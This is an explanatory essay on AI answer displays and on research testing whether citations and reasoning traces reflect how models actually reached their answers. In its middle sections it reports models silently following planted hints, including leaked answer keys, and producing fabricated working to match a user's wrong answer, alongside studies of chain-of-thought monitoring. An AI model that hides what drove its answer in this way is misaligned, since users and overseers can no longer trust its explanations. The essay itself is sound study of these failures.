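# Whether AI Citations, Confidence Scores and Tool Logs Give Users Real Transparency

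## What AI systems show beside their answers, and what would count as transparency

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often show other information beside their answers. This may include links to web pages, a number for how likely the answer is to be right, or a side panel with a summary of the model's reasoning or a list of the searches it ran. Here, *display* means anything that appears beside an answer to account for it. In its developer guide to using Gemini with web search, Google recommends citations because they "build user trust".

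Whether a display deserves that trust depends partly on what transparency means. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports little agreement on what the word means, for whom and in what contexts. It separates governance-facing transparency, such as independent audits and information about training data, from the user-facing kind that people meet while using a system, such as source citations, confidence indicators and plain-language explanations. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) also finds no agreed definition and adopts a working one, that transparency enables people to form an appropriate understanding of what a system can and cannot do, how it works, and how to use or control its outputs. By that standard, more text on the screen adds transparency only if it gives the reader a more accurate understanding of one of these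 things.

### An invented example

Suppose a user asks an assistant when the Calder Street Bridge opened to traffic. (The bridge, its town and everything else in this example are invented.) The assistant replies that the bridge opened in 1931, and four displays come with the answer:

- two citations, one to the town's history page and one to an anniversary supplement of the local newspaper;
- the words "90% confident";
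- a reasoning summary: "I looked for the opening date and compared two sources, which agree";
- a list of two searches, "Calder Street Bridge opening date" and "Calder Street Bridge opened 1931".

Real products come close to this. Google's guide uses the example of asking who won the Euro 2024 football championship. The software returns the answer (Spain), two search queries, two web sources, and links that tie each part of the answer to particular sources. The same feature has also included a confidence score, whose meaning users might not guess. Google's reference page *GroundingMetadata* defines it as confidence that a source supports a claim, not that the answer is right. The score's field is empty from Gemini 2.5 onwards.

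The reasoning panel calls for more caution because users of the leading commercial systems do not see the *reasoning trace*, the working text that many current models write before they answer. OpenAI hides the raw text and returns a summary to developers who ask for one. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the visible text is always a summary written by a different model, and on many models it is hidden unless the developer turns it on. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) observes that people often read reasoning traces as accounts of where an answer came from. Someone who reads a summary that way is relying on another model's condensed version of the trace.

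Such a summary can read naturally and still contain no information about how the model arrived at its answer, as a sample in OpenAI's documentation shows. The question is "What is the capital of France?", and the summary describes the answer as "a well-known fact", mentions Paris's history and art, and includes a decision to be brief.

### How the answer comes about

A *language model* is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers set the model's parameters, the numbers it computes with, by training it on enormous amounts of text. What the model learns about bridges or capital cities is spread across those parameters. They don't record which document a fact came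 from, so the model can produce an answer such as "1931" without a source.

The same procedure can produce most of the other text on the screen. Both "90% confident" and a paragraph of reasons may be more predicted tokens. Liao and Vaughan point out that training teaches models to generate plausible text without grounding it in facts, and that this also affects the explanations models give of their own outputs.

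In *retrieval-augmented generation*, the system retrieves documents relevant to the question, then uses them to generate an answer (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*). The documents become part of the text from which the model predicts its next token, adding to what it learned in training rather than replacing it. The year 1931 could therefore come from the town's page, from training, or from both.

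A *tool call* is a request from the model to an outside program. The model writes the request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the model's input as text. In Anthropic's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model calls a program named get_weather, the software returns "20°C, sunny", and the model writes the sentence the user reads. A model that works through a task in steps like these is an *agent*.

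The software that runs the tools can keep a record of each request and result, called a *tool log*. The list of searches in the bridge example is a very small one. The software writes the log, whereas a model writes the reasoning summary. *Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon Web Services, emphasizes this difference. It calls a model's own narration "a status update, not auditable evidence", and takes the evidence for its display from the recorded trace of tool calls instead.

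### Faithful, plausible and post-hoc

Much of the confusion about explanations comes from treating plausibility and faithfulness as the same property. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued for keeping them separate. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. Readers can judge an explanation's plausibility by reading it, but not its faithfulness, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation.

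An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the system reached its answer. In one thought experiment, a system highlights words in a text to explain its verdict on that text. It highlights random content words when the verdict is right and random punctuation marks when the verdict is wrong. Users trust the explanations that look better and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any verdict.

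The same mismatch does harm in other settings. A judge might read a convincing account of why a program rates a defendant as likely to reoffend and mistake it for the program's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this setting, because it has legal consequences. They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

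A *post-hoc justification* is an argument for an answer, constructed after, or independently of, the process that produced the answer. One way to produce one is to train a second text generator on human-written explanations and have it give reasons for the first model's decisions. These reasons will tend to be plausible, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful.

A citation can support a claim and still be unfaithful, meaning that the cited page played no part in producing the claim. Wallat and colleagues use the example of a question about Germany's capital. A model may have "Berlin" from training, then find a retrieved page that says Berlin is the capital, and cite it. Any reader can confirm that the page supports the claim, but the output doesn't show that the citation is unfaithful, because a faithful citation would look identical.

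A justification of this sort can also be useful. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's point that people often reach an answer quickly and reason out a defence of it afterwards. The defence misdescribes how they got there, but it helps a listener who can use it to verify the answer. For example, if a program reports that a maze is solvable and draws a path, anyone can check that the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, even if they don't know how the program found it.

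Faithfulness does not guarantee good reasoning. Fok and Weld mention a program for classifying lung cancer that justifies a diagnosis by highlighting an artifact outside the lung. If that highlight is faithful, it accurately shows a bad reason. In the bridge example, a faithful summary might read, "I took the first year that appeared near the bridge's name." A user who saw it would be better informed and would be right to trust the answer less.

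### Three questions to ask of a display

These distinctions give three questions that apply to citations, scores, reasoning and logs alike:

1. Is the display true?
2. Does it reflect what produced the answer?
3. Can a user with limited time act on it?

Liao and Vaughan hold that an explanation should at least be faithful, understandable and useful, criteria that largely overlap with those used here. Truth is a separate criterion because a justification can be true without being faithful. A display is true if the cited page supports the sentence (*citation support*), the listed searches took place, and answers marked 90% are right about nine times in ten (*calibration*). A display can be true even when the answer is false. If the town's history page has the wrong year, a citation to it still supports an answer that repeats the error.

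Because the bridge is invented, we can stipulate how the model produced its answer. Suppose it had already learned "1931" in training, included the year in its second search query, and cited two pages that contained it. The town's page gives 1931 as the year the bridge opened to traffic, but the newspaper supplement, which is forty pages of scanned print, gives it as the year construction began.

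The citation to the town's page is then true but unfaithful, and it is very easy to act on because the user only has to click once and read one sentence. The newspaper citation is false, and few users will read far enough to find out. The reasoning summary includes a false claim that the sources agree and omits where the year came from, yet it is probably the most reassuring thing on the screen.

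The list of searches is accurate in every item. A reader might notice that the second query already contains the answer, "1931", and suspect that the model had the year before searching. But the model could have taken it from the first query's results, and the list doesn't show which happened. The "90% confident" figure might be accurate over thousands of answers, and it can help a user decide whether to check this one, but it doesn't show where to look for a mistake.

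Some newer displays try to report directly on what shaped an answer. Anbalagan and colleagues propose one that pairs a short rationale with a ranked list of tool outputs, each labelled High, Medium or Low. By default, 40% of an output's score comes from how close it is in meaning to the final answer, most of the rest from its similarity to the model's recorded reasoning steps, and a small part from its position in the trace. The team calls these "influence" scores but states that they are "not causal attribution".

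The caveat matters because the town's page would probably score well for containing almost the same statement as the answer, even though in this example it contributed nothing. The design also lets the user exclude a source and run the question again, which comes closer to showing what caused the answer. If the answer is still 1931 without the town's page, the assistant did not need that page to produce it.

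### Checking an answer and understanding a system

How much each of these failures matters depends on what the user is trying to do. Someone writing a plaque for the bridge wants to know whether 1931 is right. A librarian deciding whether to recommend the assistant for local history wants to know how it will behave on the next hundred questions.

Fok and Weld separate these two aims and argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. They hold that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer with less effort than working it out from scratch. A quoted passage from a trusted source does this for a factual question. The numerical weights of a large linear model may faithfully show how it reached its output, but nobody could check the answer by reading them. Learning that a model reasoned badly is also of limited help to the plaque writer, because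 the year may still be correct and the writer still has to establish it.

This seems right for the plaque, except that a page the model cited after the fact may support the answer while other pages contradict it. Suppose a third search result gave 1932, and the model passed over it because it already had 1931. The plaque writer opens the town's page, sees that it agrees with the answer, and stops checking. The citation is accurate, but it has led the writer away from the conflicting evidence.

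The case for faithfulness is also stronger when documents are harder to read. Wallat and colleagues make this case for law and medicine, where sources are complex and comparing a claim with the cited page may not be enough. A reader who cannot confirm that a long clinical guideline supports a recommendation has to assume that the recommendation came from the guideline. Fok and Weld's position is strongest where a single passage settles the question, and they treat ease of verification as a spectrum, with most real tasks much harder to verify than the maze.

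The librarian needs a different kind of evidence. Liao and Vaughan distinguish a functional understanding of a system (what it can do) from a mechanistic one (how it works). A record of how often the "90%" answers proved right would help with functional understanding, but it takes many answers to build. The citation that helped the plaque writer is misleading for mechanistic understanding, because it suggests that the assistant took the year from the town's page. If the town later corrects the page to 1932, an assistant that relied on it should change its answer. This one may keep answering 1931 and linking to the corrected page.

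## Testing whether a written explanation reflects how the answer was reached

The reasoning summary in the bridge example described a comparison of two sources, although the year had come from training. Reading the summary more closely would not have revealed this. A tester has to run the assistant on several versions of the question that differ in one respect, and check whether the explanation mentions that difference when it changes the answer. Most of what researchers know about the faithfulness of written explanations comes from such experiments.

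### How the test works

A tester can check an explanation by asking the same question again with one thing changed and comparing the answers. The change can be something that should make no difference, such as an added remark that a professor favours one of the options. If the answer switches to that option, the remark probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it. The tester can also remove or reverse a fact that the explanation relies on. If the answer stays the same, that casts doubt on the explanation, though not conclusively, because the answer may have another sufficient reason. Some tests of citations apply the same idea by planting altered text in a source.

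Researchers mostly test explanations by adding a remark to the question and checking whether the explanation mentions it, because they then know what the explanation should contain. They call the remark a *hint* and usually have it suggest a wrong option. If the model then switches to that option, better reasoning is an unlikely cause.

Suppose the librarian from the bridge example tries this on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about local history, each with four options. (These counts are invented.) For each question the librarian records the assistant's answer, picks a wrong option that the assistant did not choose, and asks again with an added line: a well-known historian believes this option is right. In the second round:

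- 600 answers stay the same;
- 300 move to the hinted option;
- 100 move to one of the other two options.

The explanation mentions the historian in 100 of the 300 cases that moved to the hinted option, so the raw disclosure rate is 33%.

That figure is a little too low. The software picks each word partly at random, so repeating a question changes some answers. The 100 answers that moved to unhinted options were split about evenly between two options, so about 50 of the moves to the hinted option would probably have happened without the hint. In those cases, the explanation had no influence from the hint to report. Excluding them leaves 250 moves caused by the hint, and the corrected rate is 100 out of 250, or 40%.

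Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a correction of this form in 2025. If *p* is the share of answers that move to the hinted option, *q* the share that move to any other option, and *n* the number of options, then the hint accounts for a fraction 1 − *q*/((*n* − 2)*p*) of the moves to the hinted option. The tester divides the raw rate by that fraction. In the librarian's case the fraction is 1 − 0.1/(2 × 0.3), or five sixths.

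The formula assumes that random changes spread evenly over the remaining options. This assumption is plausible when the hint is wrong but fails when the hint is right, because a model that missed a question once will often get it right on a second try without help.

### Hint experiments from 2023 to 2026

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman established the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 reasoning problems with a bias built into the prompt. In one version, the prompt began with solved examples in which the right option was always (A), and in another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the models justified the biased answers on other grounds in their written reasoning. The team read 426 explanations for biased answers and found one that mentioned the bias.

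An online essay, *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, points out that this design compares similar cases and does not edit the reasoning. ("CoT" means chain of thought, the usual research term for written reasoning.) The result rules out the possibility that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning, but it doesn't show how much the reasoning influenced the answer.

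GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 wrote out steps only because the prompt asked for them, whereas developers train newer reasoning models to write long traces before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test whether these traces reveal more about what influenced the answer. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek-R1's. The traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that a trace includes everything that influenced the answer.

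*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. It used 300 exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints, for 41,832 runs in all. One hint only reordered the options. The other five added text, and with them the models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. A language model acting as judge found that the trace disclosed the hint in 7,161 of those cases (69.7%). Young did not correct for answers that would have changed anyway. Rates for single models ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and a model's size barely predicted its rate.

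By this judge's count, the kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| What the hint tells the model | Cases where it moved the answer | Traces that disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
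| The automated grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The two hints with the lowest rates are also the closest to everyday use. Many users mention their own opinion or an expert's, or continue a long conversation in which the assistant has already given an answer, but few give it a stolen answer key.

But both the ordering and the overall rate depend on how the traces are scored. When Young also scored the same traces with a keyword search, backed by a panel of three judge models for unclear cases, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%. The professor hint went from second lowest to highest, at 97.3%, while the earlier-conversation hint stayed near the bottom, at 68.6%. The professor hint may have risen partly because the keyword search counted any mention of the professor's opinion, whereas the main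 judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. Qwen3.5-27B's rate rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1, which Chen and colleagues had put at 39%, scored 74.8% with Young's main judge. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model explain the gap. Because a disclosure rate depends on the model, the hints and the judge, rates from different studies can't be compared as if they measured the models alone.

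Models may also acknowledge wrong hints, which the standard test uses, more often than correct ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles. In its traces, the model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If other models behave similarly, the standard test overstates how often models disclose a hint in the common case where the user's suggestion is correct.

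More recent commercial models still follow simple hints without saying so. Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 60 questions each, using only questions the model could at least sometimes answer correctly without a hint. All 11 models chose the hinted wrong option without mentioning the hint more often than they chose that option without a hint. The difference was 3 percentage points for the most transparent models and 38 for GPT-5.5. Sixty questions is a small sample, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be noise.

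Some researchers object that the test is too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because leaving something out is different from stating something false. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how this could happen. A model makes many small choices as it writes, and a hint can influence them while each written step still looks sound. For example, a trace might weigh two plausible dates for a bridge and settle on the one the historian favours without stating anything false.

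The objection is reasonable for someone who only wants to check the answer, because sound steps are worth reading whatever prompted them. It is much weaker for the librarian, who needs to know that if the next visitor has a different opinion, the assistant's answer will probably change to match it.

### Explanations written after the answer

Hint tests infer the process from outside, but for a few short prompts researchers have examined the computation itself. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers identified patterns of activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how those patterns affect one another. In one case, the model had to add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

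The model reached 95 by combining two parallel paths, one that roughly estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit exactly. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1. The researchers found no such procedure inside the model. They suggest that it learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic on its own.

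This is a harmless post-hoc justification. Carrying the 1 is a correct method, and anyone can use it to confirm that the sum is 95. The explanation is unreliable only as evidence of how the model reached the answer, so someone who took it at face value would predict the wrong kinds of error.

In a second, less benign case, the researchers asked the model for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, which it had no direct way to compute, and told it that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model needed a cosine of about 0.8 to arrive at 4, and it wrote 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the written calculation changed to match. On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 64, the model reached 8 whatever the user suggested, yet both written calculations look like ordinary working.

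Anthropic acknowledges that this method captures only a fraction of the computation, that some of what it shows may be an artifact of the tools, and that a person needs a few hours to make sense of what it shows for a prompt of a few dozen words. Reasoning traces run to thousands of words. The arithmetic case proves that a fluent explanation can misdescribe how the answer was reached, but it cannot show how often that happens.

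An explanation built backwards from an answer can also be false, which matters even to readers who don't care how the answer was reached. *Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, a 2026 paper, tested this by giving models questions with the correct answers and asking them to explain why those answers were correct. The questions, from the benchmarks HotpotQA/R4C and MuSiQue, required combining several facts. The explanations often didn't match the benchmarks' reference reasoning, even on questions the model could answer without help. They left out key facts, followed faulty reasoning or added irrelevant steps.

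Matching a reference is a strict standard because a question can have more than one valid route to its answer, but omitting key facts is harder to justify. Giving the models the supporting evidence along with the answer helped substantially on HotpotQA/R4C and less reliably on MuSiQue. Users make a similar request when they ask an assistant to justify an answer it has already given, and they should check the reasons as well as the conclusion.

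Written reasoning can still affect the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. On some tasks the answer depended heavily on the text, and on others it hardly changed. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasons into models' traces for leaving an expected item off a list, and this reliably changed the lists. When the researchers asked why the item was missing, in 30,000 cases, the models usually did not disclose the inserted reason. An answer counted as disclosure only if it stated that reason and presented it as the model's own, so the true disclosure rate may be somewhat higher than measured.

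In that experiment, the trace influenced the answer, but the later explanation left that influence out. When a user asks "why did you say that?", the model generates new text, which may not be based on the trace.

### What a summary removes

The open-weight models in Young's test return their raw traces. The leading commercial assistants could do the same, but their makers choose not to. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, its reasons for hiding the raw text included user experience and competitive advantage, since a rival can train its own models on long traces. OpenAI also wanted to use the trace to monitor the model, which meant not training the model to make the text presentable, and it did not want to show users unpolished text.

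The argument from user experience has some merit, because few people would read a long trace to check one multiple-choice answer. In Young's test, which used questions with four options, the median trace length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens, depending on the model.

Summarizing a trace can remove its most revealing parts because they are often brief. In the bridge example, the raw trace might have contained "I remember 1931, so let me confirm that", which a summarizer could easily reduce to "I looked for the opening date". The shorter sentence is accurate, but it omits the reader's only clue that the model recalled the year before searching for it.

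The answer that users read can omit much of what appears in the trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, examined 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint, searching both the trace and the final answer for words related to the hint. The words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. In the extreme case of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of traces contained the words, but none of its 819 answers did. For Qwen3.5-27B, the words appeared in the trace alone in only 19.6% of cases.

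These figures are rough because the search terms include common words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can appear in a long trace for reasons unrelated to the hint. The gap may therefore be smaller than it looks. Young also compared traces with answers, not with summaries. A good summary might well keep the mention of the hint, but the user cannot tell whether it did.

Summaries also make testing harder. When an outside researcher runs a hint test on a commercial model and the summary doesn't mention the hint, the researcher can't tell whether it was left out by the model that wrote the trace or the one that summarized it, because only the company can compare the two texts.

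### When the task is too hard to do without writing

So far the evidence gives little reason to trust a trace as an account of the model's reasoning. The best reply comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad rather than as the model's description of its own reasoning. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If a task needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, much as a person multiplying large numbers needs paper, so its answer depends on what it wrote. But following a hint that simply names an option takes no intermediate results, so a model can do it without writing anything about the hint.

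METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this argument on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. It replaced multiple-choice questions with hard mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes lucky guesses very unlikely. It kept only problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten, so a correct answer must have come from the clue. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some gave the answer outright, and others required the model to solve another puzzle first. In one example, an exchange of emails shows that the answer is the solution to a brainteaser plus 4.

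METR measured how much the models needed written reasoning to interpret each clue by having them try without it. In 21,272 runs with clues they could not interpret without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. It says its labels for those three may have been wrong.

That number is based on a looser standard than the one in the hint studies. In one of METR's own illustrations, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The imagined trace gives a dream as the source of the numbers, but it shows 8 being multiplied by 2 and 7 being added. It passes because it includes all the steps, even though the source is false. Under the stricter rule, which requires a mention of the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The looser standard is enough for a user who wants to follow a calculation, but not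 for one who wants to know which source an answer came from.

METR also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem and the trace but not the clue, and had it judge whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the cases where a clue was used and wrongly flagged about 4% of honest solutions. Even traces that never mentioned the clue usually contained evidence of its use, such as an answer that the visible mathematics did not support. An automated reader with the full text can evidently learn a lot from an unfaithful trace, but a person with only a summary has much less evidence to work with.

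Without special prompting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR used a prompt it describes as rather unnatural to make the models rely on them. That prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

Dhoot's experiment supports the same conclusion without relying on that prompt. Alongside the simple hints, the models received hints in code, such as a statement that the right letter is (X + D) mod 4, counting A as 0. X is then 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which means C. With coded hints, silent following fell to at most 5 percentage points above the level expected with no hint. When models used the coded hint, they generally wrote out the decoding. Dhoot acknowledges that the low rate of following may mean the models were unable to decode the hint silently, or that they had no tendency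 to use it.

How much written reasoning a task requires also depends on the model. Dhoot measured this as the difference between a model's accuracy at decoding a hint with written reasoning and its accuracy when answering immediately. Most of the 11 models needed to write out their reasoning to multiply multi-digit numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did not. The argument from difficulty still holds for tasks that a model cannot do silently, but testing one model cannot establish which tasks another model cannot do silently.

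A model can produce the year a bridge opened in a single step, so its written reasoning does not have to include the real reason for the answer. The written reasoning for a long tax calculation is more likely to include the figures that the answer depends on, and a user who can see those figures can check them one at a time.

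## Checking whether a cited source supports the claim

Unlike a hint test, a test of citation support needs only the answer and the pages it cites. It doesn't show whether the model used those pages or whether their content is accurate.

### The checks in order

Suppose the assistant from the bridge example writes that the Calder Street Bridge, a steel arch designed by the engineer Ada Marsh, opened in 1931 after three years of work, and puts one link at the end. (The bridge and Marsh are both fictional.) That sentence contains four claims, covering the bridge's type, its designer, the year it opened and how long the work took. A page that gives only the opening year supports just one of them.

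The tester starts by splitting the answer into single claims. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so the tester replaces words like "it" with the name of the thing they refer to, such as "the Calder Street Bridge". The tester keeps words like "probably" and "in most cases", because they affect how much evidence the claim needs.

Software can split a text into claims to check, but it misses some. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) used a language model to split the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. Two annotators reviewed the output for 100 summaries and found only 24 faulty claims among 1,379, but also 273 facts that the software had skipped, which would therefore go unchecked.

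Next, the tester opens each link and notes whether a page loads. It helps to record paywalls and blocks on automated visitors separately from addresses that never existed, because they are different problems.

If the page loads, the tester checks whether it is about this bridge or about Calder Street in general. This takes seconds, and most links from leading models pass.

Last, the tester checks whether the page states the exact fact by finding the relevant passage and comparing its names, dates, numbers and strength of wording with the claim. The page may support the claim, contradict it or not mention it. Confirming that the page doesn't mention it takes longest, because the tester has to read to the end.

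### Recall and precision

Researchers usually sum up these checks in two numbers. *Citation recall* is the share of claims supported by their cited pages. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that help support their claims.

*Wyvern* (2026), a paper on generating research reports, gives the formulas. Let *f*(*c*, *R*) be 1 if the pages in the set *R*, read together, support claim *c*, and 0 if they don't. Recall is the sum of *f* over all claims, each with its own cited pages, divided by the number of claims. For precision, a citation counts if two things hold:

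- the claim's cited pages together support it;
- either this page supports the claim by itself, or the remaining pages fail to support it without this one.

Precision is the number of citations that count, divided by all citations.

Here is an invented answer with ten claims and eleven citations:

| Claim | Citations | What the cited pages contain | Claims supported | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
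| 1 to 5 | One each | The fact | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | Two | Half of the fact each | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | Two | The fact on one page, only the topic on the other | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | One | A different figure | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | One | Nothing on the point | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | None | | 0 | 0 |

Recall is 7 out of 10, or 70%. Precision is 8 out of 11, or 73%.

A tester needs both numbers because a system can easily raise recall by attaching every retrieved page to every sentence, or precision by citing sources only for the safest sentences. Neither number distinguishes claim 8, which the page contradicts, from claim 9, which the page doesn't address, although a user would want to know about the contradiction first.

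In a 2023 audit, Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford put 1,450 queries to four AI search engines. About half of the generated statements had no supporting citation, and only about 75% of the citations supported their statements, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. The engines have changed a great deal since then.

### How many claims to check

The librarian deciding whether to recommend the assistant needs to estimate its error rate. Suppose the true rate is about 11%, and the librarian wants an estimate that falls within three percentage points of it 95 times in 100. The number of claims to check is 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where *p* is the expected rate and *d* is the margin. With *p* at 0.11 and *d* at 0.03, that comes to 418 claims, or about 14 hours of work at two minutes a claim.

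The formula assumes that claims fail independently, but claims in one answer often rest on the same few pages, so one misread page can cause several of them to fail. The Google summaries show this clustering. They averaged about 13 claims each, and 11% of all claims failed. If failures were independent, about 22% of the summaries (0.89¹³) would contain no failed claims, but Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% contained none. Variation in summary length explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

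Statisticians allow for clustering by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims per answer and *ρ* measures how alike the claims in one answer are, from 0 (no more alike than claims from different answers) to 1 (all pass or all fail). A *ρ* of 0.1 seems a fair guess for the Google summaries, because at that value a standard model of clustered errors predicts that 38% of thirteen-claim answers will have no failures. The librarian would then need to check about 920 claims, or every claim in 71 answers. Checking one random claim from each of 418 answers would give the same margin of error with less than half as many checks.

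Adding more claims to the librarian's sample does not correct for an unreliable checker. Suppose the checker misses one in ten unsupported claims and wrongly fails one in twenty supported ones. If 11% of claims are actually unsupported, the checker will fail about 14%, and the margin of error does not account for that difference.

Most large studies use a language model to judge whether a source supports a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight such judges with reference labels, using F1, a score that penalizes both misses and false alarms (a perfect score is 1). The best judge scored 0.91 at deciding whether a page was relevant. Scores for deciding whether the page supported the exact fact ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, too close together to rank the eight judges. The benchmark is deliberately hard, and only 18.4% of its citations support the fact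 they are cited for, so judges may do better on ordinary citations.

### The audit of Google's AI Overviews

Google says that more than 2 billion people see AI Overviews, its search summaries. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending queries from the United States and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. They split these into claims and used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to compare each claim with the full text of the pages that the overview cited, which produced 98,020 verdicts.

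The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, a few of them only in vaguer terms. Another 4.1% conflicted with the pages. One overview, for example, described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but the cited pages described a loop around it that did not enter orbit. This 4.1% includes cases where the cited pages disagreed with each other, as two did about the year of a film. The remaining 7.0% did not appear in the text the team retrieved. For example, one overview said Coachella tickets were available on AXS, but no cited page mentioned AXS.

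Two annotators relabelled 100 of the verdicts and agreed with 98, which is good evidence that the judge applied the labels properly to the text it had. A bigger worry is that the team did not collect pages from Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the overviews that cited them, the failure rate would drop from 11.0% to about 5.3%.

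Weather queries also raise the failure rate. Only 48% of climate claims passed, mostly because forecast pages had changed by the time the crawler reached them. Health claims had the highest pass rate, at 94.8%.

The judge compared each claim with all the pages cited in the overview, so a claim passed even if the supporting page was attached to a different sentence. A user who opened only the link nearest a claim would find support less often than this result suggests.

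### Long reports with many citations

A deep research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with links throughout. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in this role on 130 research questions. For each pair of claim and citation, it checked whether the link worked, the page was on topic and the page supported the claim.

More than 94% of links worked for 12 of the 14 models. For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 80% of citations were on topic, but the share that supported the facts attached to them ranged from 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5). The gap was clearest for GPT-5.4, where practically all links worked and 94% of citations were on topic, but only 48% supported the attached facts. A reader who only checked that each link opened a page on the right subject would find almost nothing wrong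 with GPT-5.4's reports.

The team also varied how many tool calls the agent could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, factual support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while scores for links and topics stayed above 92%. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls. The figures at two calls may be unreliable, since the paper gives percentages without counts, and GPT-5.4's exact figure of 78.6% could come from just 14 citations, 11 of them supported. The decline for Claude Opus 4.6 is smoother and easier to believe.

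There are other reasons to treat the levels with care. The authors work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, so this is industry research on products that businesses buy. A language model did the judging after the team reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand. For the topic check, the model saw source text cut to 5,000 characters. The paper mentions no such cut for the factual check, so shortened pages don't obviously explain the low factual scores.

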